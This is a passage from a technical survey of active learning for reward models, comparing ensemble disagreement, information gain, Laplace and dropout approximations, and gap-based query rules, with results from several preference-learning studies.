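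A Laplace approximation builds an ensemble from a single trained model. After ordinary training, it measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If changing a weight hardly affects the loss, the labels barely constrain that weight, and many other values would be plausible. The method represents the plausible weights by a normal distribution centred on the trained ones, and each random draw from it serves as one member.

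*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the approximation only to the reward model's last layer, which has about 512 weights. The required matrix then has about 262,000 entries, compared with nearly 5 quadrillion for all 70 million weights of the language model.

With the usual penalty on large weights, this matrix is the exact Bayesian version of H from the linear model, so the variance of the reward gap across the random draws is the square of the pair's width. A last-layer Laplace approximation and a distance score calculate the same quantity, and both depend equally on the quality of the network's features.

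Cercola and colleagues compared two versions of their method with random pairs, using another reward model in place of human annotators. Both versions chose the first answer by its score under one random draw. One then chose the second answer by the variance of the predicted preference, and the other chose a high-scoring second answer. After 1,400 labels, the trained reward model's accuracy was 59.6% with the variance version, 59.3% with the high-scoring version, and 56.1% with random pairs.

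In a single run with 3,500 labels, accuracy was 63.5% when high-scoring answers were compared with each other, 58.7% when pairs were chosen by variance, and 54.9% when they were chosen at random. Accuracy with random pairs was lower in the longer run, which suggests that chance accounts for some of these differences. The experiments didn't include an ensemble.

Epistemic neural networks add a random input to a single network, and each value of that input corresponds to one ensemble member. In a common design, a small additional network combines the random input with the main network's features. Part of this small network has fixed random weights, and training adjusts the rest to cancel their effect on the labelled pairs. Where there are no labels, the effect remains and the members' predictions vary. The fixed weights provide the diversity that an ordinary ensemble gets from its starting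 weights, and each new member takes very little extra computation. But the amount of disagreement depends on how large the developer makes the fixed part, and the members still share the main network's features.

Dropout, the basis of AE-DPO's score, can also replace an ensemble. If developers leave it on after training, repeated predictions for the same pair will differ, and their variance can measure disagreement. This method needs only one training run and one stored model. However, every prediction uses weights from that run, and the variation depends partly on how many units the developers switch off.

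Shin and colleagues compared dropout with an ensemble on recorded robot and traffic data, again using a program instead of human annotators. The table shows the five datasets where they had first confirmed that a good reward function made a clear difference. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to training on the true reward.

| Dataset | Random pairs | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement |
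|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 |

The ensemble did better than random selection on four of the five datasets, while dropout did better than random selection on only one. Each figure is an average of only three runs, but dropout scored below the ensemble every time. Clarke found no significant difference between the two in CartPole, where neither did better than random selection.

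Adapters such as LoRA let ensemble members vary more than separate heads do. Each member has its own small set of added weights in many layers of a shared language model, so it can change the internal features as well as the final score. If each adapter is 1–2% of the model's size, five of them add 5–10% to storage. Each member still needs its own training and its own pass through the whole network. LoRA also usually starts with no effect on the output, so members begin with the same internal features and diverge only as they train. Any errors they inherit from the shared model are likely to remain in all of them.

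### Asking only when plausible models disagree

A system can ask a human about every pair whose disagreement exceeds a threshold, instead of ranking pairs by disagreement. With a threshold of 0.01 on the variance of the probabilities, it would ask about the court summaries and the translations of "kichwa" but not about the thank-you notes. As labels accumulate, the ensemble members' predictions for similar pairs move closer together, and the system stops asking about them.

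A threshold on votes may never have this effect. If people are evenly divided about a pair, the predictions will gather around 50%, and some will fall on each side of it even if they are very close together.

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, provide a theoretical basis for asking only when models disagree. Their algorithm, AURORA, considers every model in a given class instead of a small sample. For each new prompt, it follows four steps:

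1. Keep every model that is still consistent with the answers so far.
2. Find the answer that each remaining model ranks first.
3. If they all rank the same answer first, use that answer without asking.
4. Otherwise, draw two answers from those ranked first by at least one model and ask a person to compare them.

Because people's choices are noisy, a single contrary answer doesn't eliminate a model. AURORA keeps a running estimate of the preferences and adds up the squared differences between each model's predictions and that estimate, counting only the pairs that people have judged. It drops a model when the total exceeds a limit β. If β were 4, a model that differed from the estimate by 0.5 on every pair would remain through 16 queries and be dropped after the 17th. Sekhari and colleagues set β high enough that, with high probability, the true model is never dropped.

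This rule ignores disagreement that doesn't affect the decision. Suppose every remaining model ranks answer B first, but half rank A above C and the other half rank C above A. A method that prioritizes pairs by ensemble variance might request a human comparison of A and C, while AURORA would use B without requesting one.

AURORA's number of queries is limited for a reason similar to APPO's. Let Δ again be the smallest difference in reward between the best answer and an inferior one. AURORA queries the human only if at least one remaining model ranks an inferior answer first. That model assigns the best answer no more reward than the inferior one, while the true model assigns it at least Δ more, so the two models differ by at least Δ on that pair. Differences this large can't persist indefinitely, because the human's responses keep eliminating models.

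AURORA's query bound is of order d²/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of candidate answers. The eluder dimension d is roughly the number of pairs one can list before the predictions for earlier pairs determine the prediction for the next pair. For a linear model, it is close to the number of features. APPO's bound has the same form, but unlike AURORA, APPO requires the value of Δ to set its threshold. AURORA's theory also covers nonlinear models and prompts chosen by an adversary.

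Sekhari and colleagues prove that any algorithm with worst-case regret as low as their algorithm's needs on the order of 1/Δ² queries on some problems.

AURORA isn't practical for neural networks because no system can check every network that fits the labels, and Sekhari and colleagues leave a practical version to future work. An ensemble is a small sample of those networks, so agreement among its members is weaker evidence than agreement among all the networks that fit. Suppose 80% of those networks rank item A above item B, and the other 20% rank B higher. Five members drawn independently from them would all rank A higher 33% of the time, and three members would do so 51% of the time.

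## Telling a close call from missing knowledge

An ensemble's average prediction hides how much its members disagree, but a human answer is worth much more when they contradict each other.

### Four predictors and three pairs

Suppose an ensemble has four members. The table shows the probability each gives that people will prefer the first item of a pair.

| Pair | Four probabilities | Average | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy of the members (bits) | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
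|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| C | 95%, 95%, 95%, 55% | 85% | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Pair A is a close call, like the two thank-you notes, and every member predicts that people will split evenly. In pair B, as with the translations of "kichwa", people probably have a clear preference, but the ensemble hasn't learned which item they prefer. In pair C, all four members predict that most people will prefer the first item, though one predicts only a slim majority.

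A system that uses only the average can't distinguish A from B. With a threshold of 82%, equivalent to ADPO's reward gap of 1.5, it requests human labels for both and leaves C to the predictor. Ranking by variance puts B first, C second and A last. A developer who can get only two labels would therefore use one for B under either approach. The other would go to A under the threshold or to C under the variance ranking.

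### Deriving the information gain

The last column of the table comes from a formula that Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derived from the aim of reducing uncertainty about a model's parameters θ as quickly as possible. If H stands for entropy, x for a pair and y for the person's answer, the expected reduction from asking about x is

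H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | x, y)]

In the ensemble, θ stands for which member is right. Before anyone answers, the four members are equally likely to be right, so the entropy of θ is 2 bits. If a person picks the first item of pair B, Bayes' rule raises the probability of each of the two members that predicted this from 25% to 45% and lowers the probability of each of the other two to 5%. The entropy falls by 0.53 bits, to 1.47. The opposite answer would swap these probabilities and reduce the entropy by the same amount. For pair A, all four members assigned the same probabilities to the answers, so neither answer would change the members' probabilities or the entropy.

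This direct calculation is too slow for large models, because the system has to update its beliefs for every possible answer to every candidate pair. With 1,000 candidates and two possible answers each, that means 2,000 updates for a single choice. Houlsby and colleagues avoid them by rearranging the expression. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) gives the derivation line by line, and its main steps are:

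H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | x, y)]

= E[log p(θ | x, y) − log p(θ)]

= E[log p(y | x, θ) − log p(y | x)]

= H(y | x) − E_θ[H(y | x, θ)]

The expectations in the middle lines run over both the parameters and the answer. Bayes' rule justifies the step between those two lines, since an answer multiplies the probability of a parameter setting by p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x). For an ensemble of K members, the last line becomes

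information gain = h(p̄) − (1/K) Σ h(pₖ)

where p̄ is the average prediction and h(p) is the entropy of a choice with probability p. The formula subtracts the average entropy of the members, which is the aleatoric part, from the total entropy. The gain is therefore high when the ensemble as a whole is undecided but its members are individually confident. The calculation needs nothing except probabilities that the members have already produced.

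For pair C, most of the expected gain comes from the less likely answer. The person has an 85% chance of picking the first item, and that answer yields only 0.03 bits. Picking the second item yields 0.79 bits, because it raises the hesitant member's probability of being right from 25% to 75%.

Variance and information gain put these three pairs in the same order, but they don't always agree. Two members that give 45% and 55% have the same variance as two that give 90% and 100%. The information gain is about 0.007 bits for the first two and 0.05 bits for the other two, because one contrary answer would rule out the member that gave 100%. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes disagreement as the popular choice for neural networks, where Bayesian methods take a lot of computation, and information gain as the state of the art for reward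 models with few dimensions.

An ensemble isn't essential to either score. Houlsby and colleagues worked with a Gaussian process, a single model that gives both a mean g and a standard deviation s for the reward gap. They replaced the logistic function with the cumulative normal curve Φ and arrived at the approximation

gain ≈ h(Φ(g / √(s² + 1))) − (C / √(s² + C²)) · exp(−g² / (2(s² + C²)))

where C is about 1.04. With a gap of zero, the gain is 0.28 bits if s is 1 and 0.005 bits if s is 0.1. A single linear reward model can use this score too, by taking s from the width of the pair.

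### Tests with noisy labels

Houlsby and colleagues tested whether the subtraction matters by building an artificial classification task with a block of noisy examples on the decision boundary. Selecting examples by total entropy did poorly. Selecting the examples that split a committee's vote most evenly also did poorly, because a vote discards each member's confidence. Selecting by information gain avoided the problem.

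On eight real classification datasets and three preference datasets, information gain was the best method or close to it. But total entropy did equally well on many of them, and Houlsby and colleagues infer that those datasets contain little noise. Without noise, each member predicts the answer with certainty, so the subtracted term is zero and the two scores are identical. The researchers made the preference datasets by converting numerical data into comparisons, so these results can't show how the methods would compare on human judgements.

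*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) used images whose exact class probabilities are known, so the epistemic uncertainty could be calculated instead of estimated. It found that selecting images by this exact value raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as selecting by entropy with the same number of labels, and needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same intermediate level of performance. In regression, *Decoupled PFNs* (2026) found that separating the two kinds of uncertainty helped most when the noise was large relative to what the model had left to learn.

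*probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, found the opposite in its classification experiments. Total uncertainty consistently did better than epistemic uncertainty, and the best methods captured only aleatoric uncertainty. The paper suggests this is because aleatoric uncertainty is high near the decision boundary, where labels are useful.

The results may conflict partly because some experiments could measure epistemic uncertainty better than others. An exact value is a better guide than an estimate from a few networks, which can be wrong in ways that total entropy is not. Houlsby and colleagues' formula also gives some support to the boundary explanation. With s at 1, the gain falls from 0.28 bits at a gap of zero to 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.04 at a gap of 3. A close call is a poor question only when the predictor already has little uncertainty about the size of the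 gap.

### When the winner is already settled

Choosing pairs by disagreement can also waste labels, because members may agree on which item people prefer but disagree on how strongly, as they do for pair C. Even after the surprising answer, the ensemble's average is 65% for the first item, so no single answer would change its choice. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared several measures of epistemic uncertainty and got the best active learning results from one that counts only disagreement about the most likely label. That measure would be zero for pair C.

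Zhao and Jun (2026) make a similar objection to methods that select pairs by width in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*. Two standard methods are G-optimal design, which selects pairs to shrink the largest width in the collection, and D-optimal design, which selects them to shrink the total volume of uncertainty about the weights. Neither accounts for where an interval lies. Suppose the plausible reward gaps run from 3 to 7 for one pair and from −0.1 to 0.3 for another. A width rule selects the first pair because its interval is ten times as wide, but only the second pair's winner is in doubt, because its interval includes zero.

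Zhao and Jun therefore divide the width by the absolute reward gap. If width is half of each interval, the ratio in the example is 2/5 = 0.4 for the wide interval and 0.2/0.1 = 2 for the narrow one. A ratio above 1 means the interval includes zero. Their design distributes labels to minimize the largest ratio in the collection. Because width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, a pair with a gap of 0.1 needs roughly 100 times as many labels as a similar pair with a gap of 1.

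The true gaps are unknown at the start, so the full algorithm estimates them as it goes:

1. Collect a first set of labels with a G-optimal design and estimate every gap.
2. Set a precision, and buy enough labels to estimate the gaps of the unsettled pairs to that precision.
3. Drop every pair whose estimated gap is larger than the precision, halve the precision and repeat until no pairs remain.
4. Ask people again about all the pairs queried in steps 2 and 3, and fit the final reward model to the new answers.

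The last step roughly doubles the number of labels. It is included because the confidence bound in the proof holds only if the choice of pairs didn't depend on the answers used to fit the model.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final model predicts the right winner in every pair of the collection. The number of labels needed depends on how small the largest squared ratio can be made and on some terms for the initial estimates, so an easy collection needs fewer labels than a hard one. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. The theorem assumes that the reward is linear in known features, that the developer knows a lower limit on how fast people's choices respond to the gap, and that no pair is an exact tie. If people really do split evenly on pair A, it violates the last assumption, and no number of labels could establish a winner.

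Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler greedy algorithm, which always asks about the pair with the highest value of

D − |g|

where D is half the length of the interval and g is the estimated gap. The result is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. It is −3 for the interval from 3 to 7 and 0.1 for the interval from −0.1 to 0.3. This score is a difference and not a ratio, and the guarantee for the full algorithm doesn't extend to it.

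The greedy rule has a proven advantage in one special case, with d pairs that each depend on a separate feature. The true gap is 1 for every pair except one, which has a small gap ε. A width rule spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² of them, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, before constants and logarithms. The case suits the greedy rule unusually well because only one pair is difficult and labeling it gives no information about the others.

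On real data, Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward model on features from a frozen Gemma 2 language model, requesting 50 labels at a time from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than random selection, smallest-gap selection, largest-width selection, D-optimal design and a threshold rule for streams. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled. Smallest-gap selection started slowly and nearly caught up, as one would expect if width matters most at first and the gap matters more later. In a February 2026 version of the paper, smallest-gap selection did catch up on a second dataset, Nectar.

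The trained reward models also had to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives at each of three label budgets, but its lead over D-optimal design was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Relying on the gap alone worked poorly in a test of the full algorithm on artificial data. Of 100 pairs, 40 had small gaps and depended mostly on one shared direction in the features. Smallest-gap selection kept choosing those 40 and left the intervals for many easy pairs wide. After 20,000 labels, it had settled far fewer pairs than any other method, and the full algorithm had settled the most.

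None of these comparisons included an ensemble or information gain. Zhao and Jun's objection applies less to these two methods than to width. For example, if the three members of an ensemble give reward gaps of 4, 6 and 8, the information gain is less than 0.01 bits.

The greedy rule has the opposite problem with close calls. If the true gap is almost zero, as with the thank-you notes, D − |g| can stay positive through a very large number of labels. For settled pairs it drops below zero and the rule stops choosing them, so a growing share of labels goes to near ties. Choosing pairs by information gain shifts labels away from near ties sooner. When the standard deviation of a gap near zero falls from 1 to 0.1, D falls to a tenth of its earlier value, but the information gain falls to about a sixtieth.

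### Choosing questions that help with other pairs

Information gain measures how much an answer reveals about all the parameters, including those that hardly affect the comparisons still in doubt. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested a rule that scores an answer by its effect on other comparisons. Their intended application is wearable robots such as exoskeletons, where a user tries a new control setting and says whether it is better than the previous one. The system has to learn both what each setting does to the user's body and which of those outcomes the user values.

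Their rule, boundary lookahead, first finds 32 settings that would give informative comparisons with the last one tried and whose effects the system could still learn to predict better. For each setting on a shortlist to try next, it then calculates how either answer would change the system's estimates and how much information gain would remain, on average, across the 32. It picks the setting expected to leave the least, so it favors questions whose answers would also settle many others.

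All 30 users in the experiments were simulated. Random selection needed 958 queries to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%, while information gain needed 563 and boundary lookahead needed 413. At two minutes per query, boundary lookahead would save a person about 18 hours compared with random selection. On a test set without the closest calls, boundary lookahead reached the same error after about 50 queries, so most of the effort went into pairs where the simulated user was nearly indifferent.

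Park and Collins also varied the noise, which affected the robot's movements, the measurements and the users' judgements. With the default settings and rewards scaled from 0 to 1, a simulated user picked the worse outcome 24% of the time when the reward gap was 0.02, 8% at 0.04 and almost never at 0.16. With more noise, every method needed more queries, but both active methods saved a larger percentage of queries compared with random selection. The formula for information gain predicts this, because random selection uses labels on noisy pairs that the subtraction rules out.

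Information gain did worse than random selection on test pairs with large gaps, and it needed more queries than random selection at the highest number of outcome dimensions. Park and Collins suggest that, with many dimensions, there are always regions where the plausible models extrapolate differently, and information gain keeps choosing queries there whether or not those regions matter. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage in both tests. It took 1.15 seconds to choose a query, compared with 0.78 for information gain, a negligible difference when each trial lasts two minutes.

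Better preference predictions didn't always lead to a better final choice. After 1,000 queries, information gain and boundary lookahead found about equally good control settings. Boundary lookahead did better only when the researchers restricted the allowed settings afterwards and reused what the system had learned.

### Matching the score to the reason

If the person who answers is also the person whose preference counts, the average prediction is the right score for deciding whether to ask, since the source of the uncertainty doesn't matter. Suppose again that an error costs $5, a label costs $1 and the person never makes a mistake. Leaving either A or B to the predictor has an expected cost of $2.50, so the system should ask about both. The expected cost for C is only $0.75, so the system shouldn't ask about it. Ranking by disagreement would be wrong here because it would put C above A.

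The answer changes if the aim is to please the next user and the system can only ask someone else. In pair B, people favour the same item 90% of the time, but the system doesn't know which item that is. Two people agree 82% of the time, so one answer cuts the chance of error from 50% to 18% and saves $1.60, more than the label costs. In pair A, two people agree only half the time, so a label saves nothing. A label doesn't help with pair C either, because no answer would change the choice. In this case, the system should ask only when its ensemble members disagree about the winner.

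Information gain is the best-founded of these scores for improving the predictor, and its advantage over total entropy should be largest where annotators are inconsistent. The case for it is weaker when the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is poor or the reward depends on many dimensions. Zhao and Jun's score suits the narrower task of finding the winner of each pair in a fixed collection. It is a poor choice if many of the pairs are near ties and it doesn't matter which item wins.

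Separating the two kinds of uncertainty can also show whether more labels are worth collecting. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, recommends averaging each kind over a large set of new examples. More labels should help if epistemic uncertainty dominates, but if aleatoric uncertainty does, it may be better to record more about each example, such as who gave each answer.

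## What happens when labels are few

Every score used to choose questions comes from a predictor trained on earlier answers. With a few dozen labels, or even a few thousand for a language model, the predictor may have learned too little to choose well. Good choices would also matter most at this stage, because each label is a large share of the total.

### What five answers can support

Take the linear model of warmth and formality. Suppose people have compared five pairs of notes in which one note is one unit warmer, and they chose the warmer note every time. The logistic loss keeps falling as the warmth weight grows, so the size of the fitted weight depends on the penalty on large weights. With a penalty constant λ of 1, the predictor gives the warmer note a 76% chance. With 0.1 it gives 94%, and with 0.01 it gives 99%. A system that asks when its confidence is below 82% would ask more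 questions about warmth in the first case and none in the other two, even though the evidence is the same. Yet if people prefer the warmer note only 70% of the time, all five answers will still favour it about one time in six.

Predictions far from the data are worse. With λ at 1, a pair that differs by three units of warmth gets a prediction of 97%, although nobody has compared notes that far apart. The pair's width also triples, from 0.41 to 1.22, so a distance score would at least mark the pair as unfamiliar.

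Checking the predictor's calibration takes labels too. Suppose a developer with 500 labels sets aside 100 of them and sorts the predictions into five bins of 20. In the bin around 80%, the observed frequency has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the developer can't reliably tell 80% from 70%. Cutting that error to 2.5 points would take 256 labels in this bin alone. The system requests labels on uncertain pairs, and those labels don't help to check its confident predictions.

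An ensemble that relies on resampling does no better with the five answers. Every sample of five unanimous answers is also unanimous, so all the predictors give the same 76% and their variance is zero. With more labels the samples do differ, but they all come from one small set. The variance of a few predictions is also noisy. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the relative standard error of their variance is 100% with three predictions and 71% with five.

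### A test of both scores on language data

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving compared a single predictor's uncertainty with ensemble disagreement on human labels. They used an existing dataset in which people compared two summaries of the same Reddit post, with 92,858 comparisons for training. Their main model, from DeepMind's Gopher family, had 417 million parameters. To make each ensemble member, they copied this model, replaced the final layer with a randomly initialised one and fine-tuned the whole network. For each member, they counted each label either twice or not at all, with equal probability.

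Gleave and Irving compared random selection with least confidence (another name for uncertainty sampling), ensemble variance and Thompson sampling, which picks one ensemble member at random and takes the pair for which that member predicts the highest reward. The system drew 16 pairs at random, revealed the stored label for the pair with the highest score, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels.

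Over five training runs with different random seeds, none of the three did significantly better than random selection. The result was the same with 1,024 labels, and also in tests on summaries of news articles instead of Reddit posts.

A failure like this could mean that the uncertainty estimates were poor, that the rules used them poorly, or that all the pairs were about equally informative. To check the estimates, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it as an "oracle" labeller. They drew artificial labels from its predicted probabilities, trained ensembles on part of this data and measured how far each prediction was from the oracle's. Because they knew the oracle's probabilities exactly, they also knew the aleatoric uncertainty of every pair.

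Disagreement among ensemble members was only weakly related to the ensemble's error, which suggests that it measures epistemic uncertainty poorly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. The latter was the best result in the study and explains about 13% of the variation in error. Larger language models did modestly better, while resampling the labels made no significant difference.

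The ensemble's average predictions, by contrast, were well calibrated, and calibration improved with more data and larger models. The least-confidence rule still failed. Gleave and Irving suggest that the noise in people's answers varied greatly from pair to pair and was often large enough to hide the epistemic uncertainty, so the rule kept choosing pairs that people judged inconsistently.

They conclude that poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty largely explain why variance failed. This is plausible, but a correlation of 0.36 still provides some information. In a simple normal model, the pair with the highest variance out of 16 would have a larger error than a random pair about 68% of the time. The task may also explain some of the failure. Even with all the training comparisons, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with people on only 61.8% of Reddit test pairs, with a margin of three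 points either way, compared with 50% for random guessing. Better selection of 4,096 labels could change only part of that 12-point gain. Five runs might miss a change of a point or two, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

Gleave and Irving name two other limits. Telling good summaries from bad is a narrow task, and random selection may work unusually well on it. The system could choose only from existing pairs of summaries, whereas one that writes new summaries might create more informative comparisons.

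### Why fine-tuned predictors stay alike

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members disagreed too little because they all started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also keeps the members similar. If Gleave and Irving are right, pretraining reduces the number of labels needed but makes ensemble disagreement less effective at reducing it further.

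*Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) describes the same problem in BERT, an older language model. Fine-tuning runs can differ in the random initialization of the final layer, the order of the data and the units that dropout switches off, yet the weights still end up close to where they started. Averaging several runs therefore improves performance only marginally. Adding a lot of noise to the weights would make the models differ more but also make them less accurate.

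*Helping or Herding?* tested the explanation more directly. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, its researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times per task to get 25 reward models. On ordinary test pairs, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy. For the smallest models on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 65.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

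When one reward model picked the best of many new outputs, others from its pretraining run scored that choice higher than models from different runs did. Larger models didn't remove this gap. For both summaries and chatbot answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best.

These results support the claim that shared pretraining suppresses disagreement. They don't establish that an ensemble with separate pretraining would choose better questions, because *Helping or Herding?* used its ensembles to score outputs, not to choose questions. The results also suggest that disagreement is more useful when a language model keeps producing new answers than when the answers come from a fixed collection like the one Gleave and Irving used.

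### Keeping the predictors apart

Another repair, which takes less compute, is the penalty that pulls each predictor towards its own starting weights. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used it on ten small networks trained on the fixed features of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. The paper's penalty weakens in proportion to the number of labels, so it matters most when labels are few. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) uses the same kind of penalty.

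In the example of five unanimous answers, if five predictors start with warmth weights from −2 to 2 and a penalty with λ = 1 pulls each towards its own start, they end up giving the warmer note between 56% and 92%, instead of all giving it 76%. This spread reasonably reflects how little five answers prove, but its size depends on the starting weights. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried three scales for the differences between starting weights and kept the one that worked best, which they could do because a larger reward model stood in for human judges. A developer with only a few hundred human labels has to guess the scale.

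For each prompt, Dwaracherla and colleagues' system wrote 100 answers and chose two to compare. Choosing the pair with the highest variance worked very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which draws two ensemble members at random and compares the answer each scores highest. The researchers suggest that the variance rule keeps selecting answers that earlier labels have shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth of the labels to match ordinary sampling with 30,000.

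After 40,000 labels, the ensemble and a single predictor were about equally good at predicting individual choices. The ensemble was much better at predicting two choices jointly, which requires estimating how the answer to one should change the prediction for the other. Disagreement is useful because it reflects this relationship, which tests of accuracy or calibration on one pair at a time can't measure.

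Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, responded directly to the negative result. They blame biased uncertainty estimates and the habit of choosing many similar pairs at once. Their method adds a second term to the information gain, so that the score for a pair with prompt x is

information gain + β (log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d)

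D(x) is large when x has few close neighbours among all the available prompts, and n(x) counts the labelled prompts in its neighbourhood. d is the number of features, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. β sets the weight of the second term, which favours unusual prompts whose neighbours have no labels yet.

Melo and colleagues explain that measuring distances among the labelled prompts alone fails at the start, because a few prompts give little information about where the rest lie and the system may even pick duplicates. Using the larger pool of unlabelled prompts solves this without requiring more labels. Like the width of a pair, the new term doesn't depend on anyone's answers, so the system can update it after each choice within a batch.

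With small networks on top of a frozen language model, the method needed 33% fewer human labels than random selection on Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries. The Reddit data came from the collection on which Gleave and Irving had found no benefit. The two studies also used different language models and kinds of ensemble, so the added term may not explain the whole difference. Still, the contrast makes it unlikely that all the pairs in that collection were equally informative.

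### Fifteen answers per person

Most tests of query selection use a program or a larger model as the judge. Shin and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which six people taught a simulated ball to reach a goal in a maze by choosing between short recorded movements.

The ensemble of neural networks took too long to retrain between questions, so each participant answered 100 random comparisons in advance. Each selection method then chose 15 of those 100 answers. Shin and colleagues repeated the test on a pool of all 600 answers. Training on the true reward would give a score of 134.6.

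| Answers to choose from | Random | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain | Dropout disagreement | Dropout information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from one person (average of six people) | 119.8 | 117.3 | 116.8 | 105.8 | 109.6 |
| 600 from all six people | 122.5 | 122.6 | 103.6 | 106.2 | 106.9 |

Random selection did better than ensemble disagreement for four of the six people, worse for one and the same for the other. When the answers were pooled, ensemble disagreement did better by 0.1, which is too small a difference to mean anything.

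Shin and colleagues attribute the change to the size of the pool. A method that takes 15 pairs out of 100 has to accept many ordinary ones. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the top 15 of 100 average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the top 15 of 600 average about 2.3. In their simulations, the system could choose from a far larger set of recorded movements, and disagreement clearly beat random selection in the same maze.

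The other columns fit this explanation less well. Information gain used the same kind of ensemble, yet its result fell by 13 points with the larger pool, and neither dropout method improved much. A larger pool gives a method with a good selection score more useful pairs to choose from, but it also gives a method with a bad score more chances to pick misleading ones. With 15 labels and one pooled test, chance could also account for much of the difference.

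### The cold start

A selection rule needs a predictor trained on labels, so a new system has little basis for its first choices. This is the cold start problem. ADPO avoids it by asking about every pair at first. A system that ranks pairs usually requests labels for a random set first, as a warm-up.

The best length for a warm-up is hard to know in advance. On a simulated running robot, Shin and colleagues tried labeling 25, 50 and 100 randomly chosen queries before switching to ensemble disagreement. Disagreement beat random selection in all three cases, with the largest lead after 50 labels. They suggest that 25 labels were too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 were nearly enough to learn the reward from random queries alone.

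Good features can make the first choices better than random even before the warm-up. Asghari and colleagues took an epistemic neural network with 100 members that had received no preference labels, and looked for the pair of answers with the highest variance for a question about whether a comment was positive or negative. The members disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral" and least about "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing. The members' random weights had no information about which answer was right, but the language model's features already distinguished a difference in meaning from a difference in wording. Asghari and colleagues picked this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the first choices are this sensible.

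Another option is to start from an existing reward model. *RewardUQ* did this with models that another group had trained on about 26 million preference pairs. But it then added at least 62,000 more pairs, so it didn't test how much an existing model would help with only a few hundred.

### Starting from what is already known

A developer may also know something about the features before asking anyone. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that first learn from demonstrations and then ask for preferences. People demonstrating a task tend to focus on some features and neglect others. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a cup of coffee may keep it away from a laptop but forget about a person nearby. The robot may then infer that distance from people doesn't matter, and have to use its first questions to correct that mistake.

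Merker and colleagues correct the robot's starting beliefs, or prior, before it asks anything. An earlier method of theirs detects neglected features from their variation in the demonstrations, and a language model votes ten times on whether each feature is relevant to the task. The robot then treats the features in three ways:

- For features that the demonstrations taught well, it keeps the estimated weight and its precision.
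- For neglected features, it discards the estimate and treats every weight as equally plausible.
- For irrelevant features, it assumes a weight close to zero, more firmly if more of the votes agree.

It then chooses the questions with the highest information gain. These mostly concern the neglected features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about them.

For the width of a pair, the same idea means giving each feature its own λ. If a developer is sure that a feature such as the font of a note doesn't matter and sets its λ to 100, a pair that differs by one unit of that feature has a width of 0.1 before any labels are collected. The width for warmth took 99 labels to become that narrow.

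In simulation, a robot arm carried a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, and the simulated person neglected one or two of the relevant ones. Merker and colleagues ran all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features with five random seeds each, and measured the true reward of the movements that the robot ranked highest. The informed prior improved this reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with information gain from the uncorrected beliefs. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the stove combinations, but the averages are a better guide because this was the best of many comparisons.

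Telling the robot only which features were irrelevant also helped, but less. Much of the benefit therefore came from discarding misleading evidence. If the method misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, it did worse at the start because it discarded a good estimate.

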